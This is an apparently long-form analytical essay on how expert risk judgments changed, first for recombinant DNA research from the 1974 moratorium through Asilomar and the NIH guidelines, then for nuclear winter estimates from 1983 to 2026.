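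Some experts wanted to go further. Roy Curtiss, who studied plasmids at the University of Alabama, sent a 16-page reply, *Letter from Roy Curtiss III to Paul Berg et al* (Curtiss, 1974), and distributed hundreds of copies. He stopped his ongoing type 1 experiments, promised not to begin any of type 2, and proposed tighter restrictions. Berg thanked him but complained that some of Curtiss's definitions covered virtually every experiment.

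### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists, roughly 90 of them American, met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide whether the pause should end. Berg chose the guests, almost all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on the condition that they publish nothing until the meeting was over.

Many of the scientists knew a great deal about genes but little about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly in Fredrickson's account, that they had too little. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The working group's report also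 included calculations along these lines, but the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb them.

James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure and a signatory of the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that the working group wanted. Singer immediately stood up and asked what had changed in six months. Almost none of the experiments needed to assess the hazard had yet been done. Lewis, by contrast, refused to sign his virus group's report and alone wrote a minority report, which asked researchers not to combine animal-virus DNA until they had developed safer vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry DNA into a cell.

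Laboratories already used physical barriers to keep microbes in. The most productive idea was *biological containment*, which meant designing microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on it. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* recounts that Curtiss offered to build such a strain.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained to the scientists how they might be sued and who might regulate them. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show the world that they could settle the matter themselves. The organizers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the statement as a whole.

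The final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and set precautions for each. Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature required only minimal precautions. Random pieces of DNA from birds or mammals, which might contain hidden viruses, required moderate-risk facilities and a host that could barely grow outside the laboratory. DNA from frogs, fish and simpler organisms usually required only low-risk facilities. The scientists deferred three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 liters of a culture that could make a harmful product.

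Berg and colleagues gave no probabilities and admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They called for stricter protection at the beginning and wrote that the dangers might prove less serious or less probable than they then suspected. They also said that risk assignments could move upward. The participants had therefore allowed for a downward revision, though scientists can easily fulfill a prediction that they may relax their own rules.

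### The NIH guidelines

The NIH funded much of this research, and its advisory committee met the day after Asilomar. The committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules and then spent most of the year writing its own. Those rules, which the NIH issued in the summer of 1976, set four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
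| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations, and other added practices |
| P3 | Air flows into the whole laboratory, so that it works like a giant hood |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, plus a second set of barriers around them |

The rules also set levels of biological containment. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses. EK2 meant a strain that geneticists had weakened further, for example by making it dependent on nutrients scarce in nature and sensitive to sunlight and bile. EK3 required additional tests of such a strain in animals. Experiments with more worrying DNA needed a higher level of physical containment, biological containment, or both.

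For EK2, the NIH required evidence that no more than one in 100 million cells would maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. This is the closest thing to a limit on risk in the episode, although it covers only the chance of survival and not the chance of harm. A milliliter of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so spilling one could leave ten survivors even if the strain met the limit. Spilling ten liters could leave 100,000, which helps explain why the scientists worried about large volumes.

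Some critics thought that laboratory barriers could not resolve their objections. In comments recorded in *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that altered organisms would certainly escape and that, unlike the pesticide DDT, they would keep multiplying after people stopped making them. Daniel Callahan, an ethicist, argued that scientists had a duty to do no harm but no duty to do this research, so they should err on the side of caution when uncertain.

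Public concern grew after Asilomar. Newspapers printed frightening headlines, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing two months later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA, studied the question. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work continue under the NIH rules with a few additions. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject, but none reached the floor of either house.

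### The evidence that lowered concern

Most of the reassuring evidence concerned K-12. The strain came from a patient in the 1920s, and by the 1970s it had spent half a century in laboratories, where it did not have to compete with gut bacteria. When volunteers in British tests swallowed K-12, it generally disappeared from their intestines within days and rarely passed plasmids to their other bacteria.

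Another experiment tested the fear that a single gene could make K-12 cause disease. Researchers took ordinary K-12, rather than one of the specially weakened strains, and gave it a natural plasmid carrying a gene for a gut toxin. The gene worked, but animals that ate the bacteria did not get sick. To cause disease, bacteria also need several other abilities, such as surviving the stomach, attaching to the gut wall and outgrowing competitors, and the toxin gene supplied none of these. A randomly chosen frog gene seemed even less likely to supply them.

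Foreign DNA also tended to be a burden. When Davis grew viruses that carried it alongside otherwise similar viruses that did not, the carriers were outcompeted. *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, published in the Harvard Crimson in February 1977, made the evolutionary argument that gut bacteria compete so intensely that most novel strains should disappear. But a gene for antibiotic resistance becomes a large advantage as soon as a patient takes the antibiotic, so this argument offers little reassurance about the type 1 experiments of the 1974 letter.

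In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease joined molecular biologists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. According to Talbot, the participants agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not convert it into a pathogen. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the papers the following year as *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*. Some of the data were new, but part of the reasoning had been available at Asilomar. At Falmouth, people with the background to judge that reasoning had time to do so.

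The same year, biologists found that most animal genes contain interruptions, now called *introns*. An animal cell copies the whole gene into RNA, then cuts out the introns before making the protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove introns, so *E. coli* given a random piece of human DNA will probably copy the DNA without making a working human protein. Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery, had been at Asilomar, where some participants already suspected that bacteria might fail to read animal genes.

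The discovery of introns was a reason to worry less about random fragments, but introns do not prevent someone from producing a protein deliberately. Researchers can make a version of a gene without introns, and by the time Talbot was writing they had used bacteria to produce human insulin and growth hormone. The discovery also had little bearing on bacterial toxins, because bacteria can read the genes for them.

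The polyoma experiments were the most direct test of the original fear. Polyoma is a virus that can give mice tumors, and even a tiny dose infects them, so mice are a sensitive test for it. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH inserted the complete set of polyoma genes into plasmids and into a virus that infects bacteria, and put these into weakened K-12. They then gave the bacteria to mice, by mouth and by injection, and looked for signs of polyoma infection.

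An opponent of the experiment sued to stop it. In *Mack v. Califano* (1978), the federal court noted that K-12 could not colonize the human intestine and that the researchers would use a derivative designed to "self destruct". The court let the work go ahead, and the results appeared in *Science* in March 1979. Living bacteria that carried the viral genes in a plasmid did not infect the mice, whether eaten or injected. Some purified recombinant DNA did cause infection when injected, mainly when it contained two copies of the viral genes end to end, but far less efficiently than the intact virus.

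European scientists had been arguing that it was far safer to study viral genes inside *E. coli* than to keep whole virus, which has evolved to infect animals. John Tooze, who put their case to the NIH in December 1977, recalls in an account published by EMBO, the European Molecular Biology Organization, that they thought the American approach "just madness". The polyoma results support their argument if the researchers would otherwise have grown the virus, but if they would otherwise have done no research at all, the work still added a small danger by creating a route to infection, even an inefficient one. The experiment also tested only one virus in one species for infection, and did not test whether exposure could cause cancer over a human lifetime.

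### Curtiss and Berg change their minds

Since Asilomar, Curtiss had studied K-12 closely to develop a weakened strain, which the NIH certified for EK2 experiments. In the spring of 1977, before the Falmouth workshop, he told the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, that putting foreign DNA into K-12 under the EK1 or EK2 rules posed no danger to people, except perhaps to an extremely careless laboratory worker. He said he had reached this conclusion reluctantly because it went against his earlier feelings.

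His revision is good evidence that the science mattered. In 1974 he had been among the most cautious experts, he knew as much as anyone about the organism, and he had spent two years working on a strain whose importance depended partly on the danger being real. But he was also involved in the politics. According to the National Library of Medicine, by June 3, 1977 he was writing about problems with how bills that would have tightened regulation defined recombinant DNA.

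Berg had also changed his assessment by October 1977. He believed that infectious disease experts almost unanimously considered K-12 safe, and he opposed a House bill to regulate the research. Other scientists who opposed legislation pointed to more than 250 studies that had produced no sign of harm. By the statistical rule for accident-free records, 250 studies without harm only put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the risk of harm per study, so this record was less informative than the laboratory tests. It was also too short to reveal a cancer that took twenty years to develop.

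In December 1979 Berg said that he and the other signatories of the 1974 letter had imagined researchers using many strains of *E. coli*, some able to live in people, along with plasmids that could spread. He doubted that they would have raised the issue in the way they did if they had known that almost everyone would use K-12 with plasmids that could not transmit themselves. On this account, the 1974 warning was partly about a different technology from the one researchers came to use. The moratorium and the guidelines had helped to make the safer version standard.

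### The rules loosen, 1978 to 1982

The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially on December 22, 1978, when it lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. It also added members of the public to the committees that supervised the work and created a procedure for making further changes.

After that the NIH revised the rules about every three months. In January 1980 it added a system for private companies to comply voluntarily. By the revision of August 27, 1982, many more experiments were exempt, most of the rest needed less containment, and fewer needed advance approval. The rules remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. When Talbot reviewed the record in 1983, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

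Not everyone approved of how quickly the rules were being loosened. In December 1979, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School reread all the NIH-sponsored risk studies and asked Fredrickson to reconsider the proposed exemption for K-12. He expected exciting results from the technology but thought that looser rules would speed up the work and increase its potential hazards.

### How much of the reassessment was political?

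The historian Susan Wright gives a less flattering account in *Molecular Politics*, which compares how the United States and Britain made policy for genetic engineering between 1972 and 1982. She describes a struggle among scientists, corporations and other interests, and argues that competition between laboratories and countries, along with scientists' fear of legislation, did much to change expert judgment. She considers the evidence too narrow because so much of it came from one weakened strain. She also argues that reports of the workshops selected the reassuring findings. The conclusion that K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen circulated widely, much more so than the concern that it might pass foreign DNA to hardier gut bacteria.

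Scientists replied that it was the first rules that had been political. Charles Yanofsky, a Stanford geneticist who had taught medical microbiology, wrote to Fredrickson in April 1977, two months before Falmouth, that the guidelines were an overreaction (Yanofsky, 1977). Researchers also pointed out that they worked with more dangerous things every day. A scientist at the drug company Abbott said he would much rather handle recombinant DNA than a known infectious agent (quoted in material filed with Fornell, 1977, *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*).

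The dates give Wright some support. The NIH issued its first major relaxation in December 1978, three months before the polyoma results appeared in print, although its own scientists had done the work and could have shared the findings earlier. It did not propose a formal program for assessing the risks until April 1979, and finished the plan that September. An agency guided only by evidence would more likely have planned the risk assessment before relaxing the rules. Several of the leading reassurances also came from scientists who were trying to stop a bill in Congress, and the drug companies' interest was plain by 1977. Data also cannot easily explain Watson's reversal at Asilomar, which came before almost any of the tests.

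Wright's point about narrow evidence is also logically sound. A finding that K-12 cannot become a pathogen does not establish that a plasmid will stay in K-12, or that yeast and other hosts are equally safe. There was evidence on plasmid transfer, including work Anderson and Smith presented in 1975, and the approved plasmids spread poorly. But a consensus about one question easily turns into a general verdict of "harmless" when people repeat it. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, were still writing of "grim hazards" that autumn, so agreement among the specialists at Falmouth had not ended the wider argument.

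Politics is a weaker explanation for the experimental results. The experiments could have shown that the toxin gene made K-12 dangerous or that the polyoma bacteria infected the mice. Either result would have been very hard to hide, because critics were reading every study and Congress was looking for reasons to act. The NIH mailed its proposed 1978 revision to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. European scientists, who did not face a vote in the US Congress, reached similar conclusions about viral genes, though they too wanted to continue their research.

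Most plausibly, evidence changed scientists' judgment about K-12, while the threat of legislation and the wish to compete affected how quickly they announced the new judgment and how broadly they applied it. The later safety record supports their conclusion, but it cannot show that they had enough evidence in 1977. Fredrickson similarly argues that judging the Asilomar meeting fairly requires ignoring both the hazards that never appeared and the benefits that did.

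### What Asilomar set aside

All of this evidence concerned accidents. David Baltimore, who opened the 1975 conference, told the participants that they would not discuss biological warfare. The organizers wanted agreement on laboratory safety in less than four days, and a debate about weapons would have made that harder.

The reasons for confidence in K-12 do not carry over to deliberate misuse. Someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would start with a microbe that already spreads and causes disease, not a weak laboratory strain, and would keep whichever altered versions survived best. Introns would not stop them either. The 1974 signatories wanted to defer Type 1 experiments because they might accidentally make infections untreatable, and the same experiments are an obvious way to do so deliberately.

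As the Asilomar conference ended in February 1975, a spokesman for the Soviet delegation said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. At the time, the Soviet government was setting up a secret program to develop weapons through genetic engineering, including antibiotic-resistant forms of the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax. It continued this work after the treaty banning biological weapons took effect that March.

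About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the conference. Many admired the earlier scientists for stopping their own experiments before anyone had been hurt, but participants also criticized the 1975 meeting's narrow guest list and definition of risk. This time the organizers invited ethicists, security experts and others from outside molecular biology, and the program included biological weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells (including the prospect of mirror bacteria) and organisms designed for release into the environment, where the containment rules of 1976 would not help.

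## Nuclear winter: estimates that fell, rose again and remain disputed

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to chill the Earth and ruin harvests, even in countries that took no part in the war. Atmospheric scientists cannot test this by experiment, the way biologists in the 1970s could test their fears by feeding altered bacteria to mice, so they rely on computer models and on evidence from wildfires and the few cities that burned in the Second World War. After more than forty years, they still disagree about whether a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would noticeably cool the planet.

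The researchers disagree about how severe the climate effects of a nuclear war would be, not about how likely such a war is. A lower estimate of the cooling might make war slightly more likely if governments feared the consequences less.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) divides the process into stages that end with the change in climate. The chain below also includes harvests.

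1. The warring countries choose their targets. A warhead that hits a city center burns far more than one that hits a missile silo in a field.
2. Each target contains a certain mass of fuel, such as lumber, plastic, oil and asphalt roofing.
3. Fires spread, and some may merge into a *firestorm*, in which a single column of hot air rises from the middle and wind rushes in from every side. A firestorm consumes nearly all the fuel inside it.
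4. The fires give off smoke. Its most important ingredient is soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight very well. Plastic and oil produce several times as much soot per ton as wood does.
5. The heat of the fire carries the smoke upward, to a height that depends on the fire and on the weather.
6. Rain washes smoke out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, usually within about a week. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer above it, can stay for years.
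7. The remaining smoke blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly, the oceans cool slowly, and rainfall declines.
8. Cold, dim and dry weather reduces harvests. Whether people starve then depends on food stocks, trade and what governments do.

Smoke can also keep rising after the fire has gone out. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which warm the air around them, and the warm air carries them higher. Because of this *self-lofting*, smoke left near the top of the troposphere may reach the stratosphere days later.

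Most of the early steps multiply together:

soot at high altitude = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per ton of fuel × share that escapes rain × share that rises high enough.

An error in any one of these six numbers throws the result off by the same factor. If an analyst overestimated each of them by a factor of two, the result would be 64 times too high. If each number were instead randomly too high or too low by a factor of two, the result would typically be off by a factor of about five.

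About 13 square kilometers of Hiroshima burned. Scientists at Los Alamos estimated that the area held 10 grams of fuel per square centimeter, or about 1.3 teragrams (Tg; 1 Tg is one million metric tons) in all. They estimated that the fire produced 0.02 Tg of soot, about 1.5% of the fuel's mass.

Disagreements about soot affect forecasts for small nuclear wars more than forecasts for very large ones. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, notes that the loss of sunlight can level off once smoke is thick enough. In the simplest model, the share of direct sunlight that gets through is *e*^(−*τ*), where *τ* (the optical depth) is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. If half the smoke were removed, smoke that had blocked 98% of the light would block 86%, while smoke that had blocked 18% would block about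 10%.

### The first estimates, 1982 to 1990

Before 1982, researchers studying how nuclear weapons affect the atmosphere had considered radioactive fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. That year the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from fires started by a nuclear war might dim the sun over most of the Northern Hemisphere. They did not estimate how far temperatures would fall.

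In *Science* in December 1983, Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated that after a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures would drop to around −20 °C in about a month. Their paper is known as TTAPS, after their initials. Their one-dimensional model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it had no winds to carry smoke around and no mild sea air to warm the land. A column over dry land most resembles the middle of a continent, and for continental interiors they projected a cooling of 30 to 35 °C. For land as a whole, they projected 10 to 25 °C.

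Three-dimensional models soon replaced the column model. They divide the atmosphere into boxes that cover the globe, so they can include winds, seasons and oceans. The oceans hold so much heat that they cool slowly and keep the coasts warmer. The seasons matter because there is less sunlight for smoke to block in winter.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who worked with such a model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in *Foreign Affairs*. In their simulations, summer temperatures over northern land fell by roughly 10 to 15 °C. They wrote that the apocalyptic conclusions of the first studies could now, on scientific grounds, be relegated to "a vanishingly low level of probability", and they thought the result looked more like a nuclear autumn. But crops fail well before the ground freezes, and they warned that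 hunger might still kill enormous numbers of people in countries that had not been bombed.

The TTAPS group (Turco, Toon and colleagues) replied in 1990 with *Climate and Smoke*, a review of the evidence. They said that corrections to their original assumptions had been "offsetting to a large degree" and that the predicted effects had therefore changed little. They gave enough detail for readers to check part of this claim.

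| Assumption | 1983 | 1990 | Effect on soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel in cities | Earliest estimates | One-half to one-third as much in some categories, such as lumber | Lower |
| Soot, as a share of the fuel's mass | About 0.5% | About 2.5% to 3% | Five to six times higher |
| Smoke that rain removes at once | 25% to 50% | 10% to 25% | Higher |

Even if the fuel correction applied to every category, these three changes together would make the soot estimate two to four times as large as before. But the better climate models produced less cooling from a given amount of smoke. The new estimate for a full-scale war was that summer temperatures over land in the northern midlatitudes would fall by an average of 10 to 20 °C, and by up to 35 °C in places.

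The claim that the errors largely cancelled is therefore fair as a description of the numbers, except that they cover different seasons. The 1983 calculation used sunlight averaged over the year, while the 1990 figures are for midsummer, when smoke does the most harm. An average over all seasons would have shown a larger fall in the estimates since 1983. Cancellation is also a weak reason for confidence, because it means the first answer was about right partly by luck, and because the people who judged which corrections to make had their own answer at stake.

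Thompson and Schneider's estimate of summer cooling, which they presented as a reappraisal, overlaps with the range that Turco and colleagues presented as a reaffirmation. By 1990 the two groups disagreed more about how to describe the cooling than about its size. Other modelers found much smaller effects, and Scouras and colleagues attribute the spread in estimates partly to different assumptions and partly to immature models.

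### The Kuwait oil fires

In 1991, Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan predicted that the smoke might cause a regional version of nuclear winter and disrupt the Asian monsoon, but neither happened. *Опасения подтверждаются* (Andreev, 2026), an article for the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reports that the smoke absorbed 75% to 80% of the sunlight, but only over the surrounding region. The smoke stayed below about 6,100 meters, and clouds and weather soon removed it.

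The forecast was wrong about how high the smoke would rise and how long it would last, which are also among the most important uncertainties for burning cities. But fires at hundreds of separate wells do not merge into one column of rising air, while a fire that covers a continuous area, as in a city, lifts its smoke higher. Rain may also have removed the oil smoke more easily. A year before the fires, Turco and colleagues had mentioned some evidence that soot from crude oil collects water more readily than other soot.

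The Kuwait oil fires tested whether very dark smoke that starts low will reliably heat itself and climb into the stratosphere, and this smoke did not. They did not test whether a firestorm can lift smoke to 10 kilometers or more. If burning cities also left their smoke at 5 or 6 kilometers, Kuwait suggests that rain would wash it out. The episode also counts against Sagan's judgment, because he publicly forecast worse effects than occurred. It is weaker evidence about the judgment of Sagan's four TTAPS co-authors, and very weak evidence about models that other people built later.

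### A smaller war, from 2007

Research on nuclear winter almost stopped when the Cold War ended. It resumed in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and their colleagues published studies of a war between India and Pakistan. In their scenario, each country drops 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities, and the fires put 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. The global average temperature falls by about 1.25 °C.

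A hundred such bombs amount to 1.5 megatons, or 0.03% of the explosive power in the war modeled in 1983. The estimates rose again in the sense that the predicted cooling, though far smaller than in TTAPS, was much larger relative to the size of the war. One reason was that all the bombs in the scenario fell on crowded cities. Another was that the new climate models extended well into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated the soot, making it rise and stay aloft for years.

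Meanwhile, the superpowers had dismantled weapons, so the largest nuclear war that countries could fight had become smaller. The National Academies say that plausible nuclear wars today would involve far fewer warheads, with lower yields, than the early studies assumed. Between 1985 and 2010, a person could therefore have lowered her estimate of the worst possible nuclear winter while raising her estimate of what a hundred small bombs could do.

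### One war, three answers

The sharpest disagreement concerns this India–Pakistan war. In 2014 Michael Mills, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and his colleagues simulated it with a model that included the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice and ozone chemistry, and found that 5 Tg of soot would cool the globe by up to 1.6 °C. In 2018 Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore got results between the two.

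| | Mills (2014) | Wagman (2020) | Reisner (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot from 100 fires | 5 Tg, an assumption | 5 Tg, an assumption | Up to about 3.7 Tg, a calculation |
| Simulation of the fires | None | Smoke rising from fires with different amounts of fuel | Flames spreading and smoke rising in a thinly built area |
| Height of the smoke | Upper troposphere, an assumption | 2 to 4 km above weak fires, upper troposphere above intense ones | Mostly the lower troposphere |
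| Effect on climate | Up to 1.6 °C of cooling | Negligible for weak fires, greater for more intense ones | No nuclear winter |

The gap comes mainly from how high the soot rose, and little of it from the total amount. Reisner's group calculated about 0.037 Tg per bomb if the blast left the buildings standing, or 3.7 Tg for a hundred, which is three-quarters of what Mills assumed. Mills and his colleagues did not simulate any fires. They started with the soot already 9 to 14 kilometers up and simulated its effect on the climate. Reisner's group simulated the fires, and most of the soot in their simulations never rose that high.

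The simulated fires were weak because they had little to burn. Reisner's group at Los Alamos had based its target on a suburb of Atlanta, and the flames did not merge into a firestorm. Robock, Toon and others objected that the centers of Indian and Pakistani cities contain much more fuel. Reisner's group responded in 2019 with a simulation that had about 73 grams of fuel per square centimeter, seven times its figure for Hiroshima. This simulation produced a firestorm, but only a small share of the fuel burned, apparently because too little oxygen reached the middle. The group still found little soot at high altitude.

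The reply also has weaknesses. The 2018 simulation followed the smoke for about 40 minutes, but Hiroshima's firestorm lasted two to three hours, and self-lofting takes days. The Los Alamos simulations also left out the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses into cloud. This heat, which also drives thunderstorms, can raise a column of smoke by several kilometers, according to the National Academies, so leaving it out biases the results toward lower smoke heights.

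Wagman's group held the soot at 5 Tg and varied the intensity of the fires. When the fires were weak, the smoke rose only 2 to 4 kilometers and had a negligible effect on climate, much as Reisner had found. More intense fires sent more smoke into the upper troposphere and changed the climate more. The same set of models could thus come close to either of the earlier results, depending on how much fuel the modelers assumed. In the same simulations, dry air or strong wind kept the smoke lower. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) examines these weather effects for an area the size of the one that burned at Hiroshima, though with only 1.3 grams of fuel per square centimeter, a tenth or less of what a city would hold.

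Mills asked what would happen if 5 Tg of soot reached the upper troposphere, while Reisner asked how much soot a particular kind of fire would send there, so they could both be right. Forecasting the results of a real war requires knowing how many of the hundred bombs would start intense fires, which cannot be determined from either study.

Of the two atomic bombs dropped on cities, only the one at Hiroshima caused a firestorm. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city, there were gaps between buildings and there was less to burn. Wagman's group assumed that all hundred bombs would start fires modeled on those of Hiroshima and of Hamburg, where Allied bombing caused a firestorm in 1943. If only half did, and the other half sent no soot to high altitude, the total would fall from 5 Tg to 2.5 Tg. But a hundred fires that each produced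 0.02 Tg of soot, as Hiroshima's did, would produce only 2 Tg, so the usual figure of 5 Tg already depends on modern cities producing more soot than Hiroshima did. They may, since they contain more plastic and taller buildings, but collapsed concrete buildings may bury fuel that would otherwise have burned.

### Wildfire smoke

In the summer of 2017, forest fires in western Canada produced a huge smoke cloud that let scientists observe self-lofting in the stratosphere. The smoke entered the stratosphere at about 8 miles (13 kilometers) and rose to about 14 miles (23 kilometers) over two months, according to National Geographic. Pengfei Yu, Robock and their colleagues tracked it with satellites and weather balloons and published the results in *Science* in 2019. When they put a suitable amount of black carbon into their climate model, the simulated smoke rose much as the real smoke had.

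Robock told Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that the observations "validated our previous calculations". Mills went further, saying they showed that models predicting devastating effects from a regional war were accurate. The magazine correctly described Mills and another scientist, Georgiy Stenchikov, as not involved in the wildfire study, but neither was an outsider to the theory, since Mills had led the 2014 simulation and Stenchikov had co-written one of the 2007 papers.

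The smoke lasted more than eight months, about 40% less time than the researchers had first calculated, according to Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating*. They had not allowed for ozone, which reacts with smoke and breaks it down. A skeptic can reasonably take this as evidence that the earlier models overestimated how long smoke stays in the air. Defenders of the theory can reply that forest smoke consists mostly of organic compounds, which ozone attacks, while smoke from cities would contain more soot.

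It is uncertain how much more soot city smoke would contain than wildfire smoke. Smoke from the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020 rose from 14 to 30 kilometers, and researchers could reproduce its rise by assuming that it was only about 2.5% black carbon. Some simulations of nuclear war have treated the smoke as pure black carbon, which would climb faster and stay up longer. The figure for burning cities lies somewhere between, but the National Academies say that nobody has established it. The 40% correction probably applies only partly to city smoke.

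The wildfires could test only part of the nuclear winter theory. They confirmed that dark smoke near the stratosphere will rise into it and keep rising. But Yu told Popular Science that the Canadian plume was around 10,000 times smaller than the smoke from a nuclear war, too small to have a measurable effect on climate. And a forest fire sending smoke to 13 kilometers does not show that a burning city would do the same.

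The National Academies used the Australian fires to estimate what share of smoke reaches the stratosphere. They estimated that the fires produced about 7.5 Tg of particles and that about 1.1 Tg reached the stratosphere. Allowing for the large errors in both figures, they calculated an average share of 28%, plus or minus 27 percentage points. That range includes both a small share like the one Reisner found and one several times larger.

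### The height of Hiroshima's smoke

In November 2026, new evidence on the question of height emerged from 1945 records, as described in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026). Theodore Van Kirk, the navigator of the *Enola Gay*, the plane that bombed Hiroshima, wrote "CLOUD GONE" in his log 97 minutes after the explosion. By then the plane was 750 to 764 kilometers away, at an altitude of about 7,440 meters. A military memorandum from the same day recorded that haze, not the curvature of the Earth, had ended the crew's view of the cloud. If so, the top of the cloud was still above the horizon when they lost sight of it.

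David Romps, an atmospheric scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues realized that this sets a minimum height. Someone at height *h* can see a horizon about √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers. For the crew that was about 308 kilometers. The cloud therefore had to be tall enough to see from the other side of the horizon, about 450 kilometers farther on. If light traveled in straight lines, this would take a height of

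450² ÷ (2 × 6,371) ≈ 16 kilometers.

Air bends light toward the ground, however, so the cloud the crew saw could have been somewhat lower. Romps and his colleagues used three reconstructions of that day's weather to calculate the bending, and ran 100,000 simulations to allow for errors in the plane's position, its altitude and the state of the air. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that the smoke had reached at least 11.3 kilometers.

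Earlier estimates had relied on photographs. In 2010 a group at Hiroshima City University examined a picture taken from an American plane and estimated that the top of the Hiroshima mushroom cloud was at about 16 kilometers, twice the figure the city had been using (Tokai 2010, *Research by Hiroshima City University reveals mushroom cloud reached height*). Researchers have estimated that Hamburg's smoke rose 9 to 12 kilometers.

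The new minimum falls inside the layer, roughly 9 to 14 kilometers up, where Mills and others place the soot. This supports their choice of height for fires like Hiroshima's and counts against any model that leaves the smoke of such a fire a few kilometers up. It does not contradict Reisner's result for a suburb with little fuel.

The inference depends heavily on two short documents. The plane was covering nearly 8 kilometers a minute, so if Van Kirk wrote his note five minutes after losing sight of the cloud, the straight-line height would fall by between two and three kilometers. His two words could refer either to smoke from the fire or to what remained of the explosion's mushroom cloud. A minimum height for the top of the cloud also does not indicate how much soot was up there. From 750 kilometers away, a thin wisp 11 kilometers up would have looked much the same as the upper part of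 a column carrying most of the city's soot.

### The state of the question in 2026

The National Academies published their review in June 2025. Congress had asked for an independent assessment of everything from the choice of targets to the effects on society, though not of radioactive fallout. The committee described four wars for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did no modeling itself and did not estimate how much any of them would cool the planet.

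The committee concluded that scientists understand the climate system fairly well but know much less about which targets countries would hit, how cities burn, what the fires emit, and how societies would respond. Historical fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed. Fire models cannot yet handle rubble well, and nobody knows how far firefighters could limit the spread after an attack. The committee also criticized studies that assume countries would fire their whole arsenals, and thought about half was more realistic.

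It recommended that US agencies organize comparisons in which different groups run their models on the same inputs. Climate scientists have done this for decades with forecasts of global warming. Such comparisons would show how much of the disagreement about nuclear winter comes from the models and how much from each group's assumptions about the fires.

Newer simulations have mostly refined the better-understood half of the chain. In *Northern Hemisphere Wintertime Stratospheric Circulation Response to Smoke Injection* (2026), Yook, Stone and colleagues ran the India–Pakistan case 16 times from slightly different starting weather. Like Mills, they began with 5 Tg of black carbon already in the upper troposphere, and added 1.7 Tg of organic smoke. In these runs, the lower stratosphere over the tropics warmed by more than 15 °C in the first month, and winds around the Arctic strengthened.

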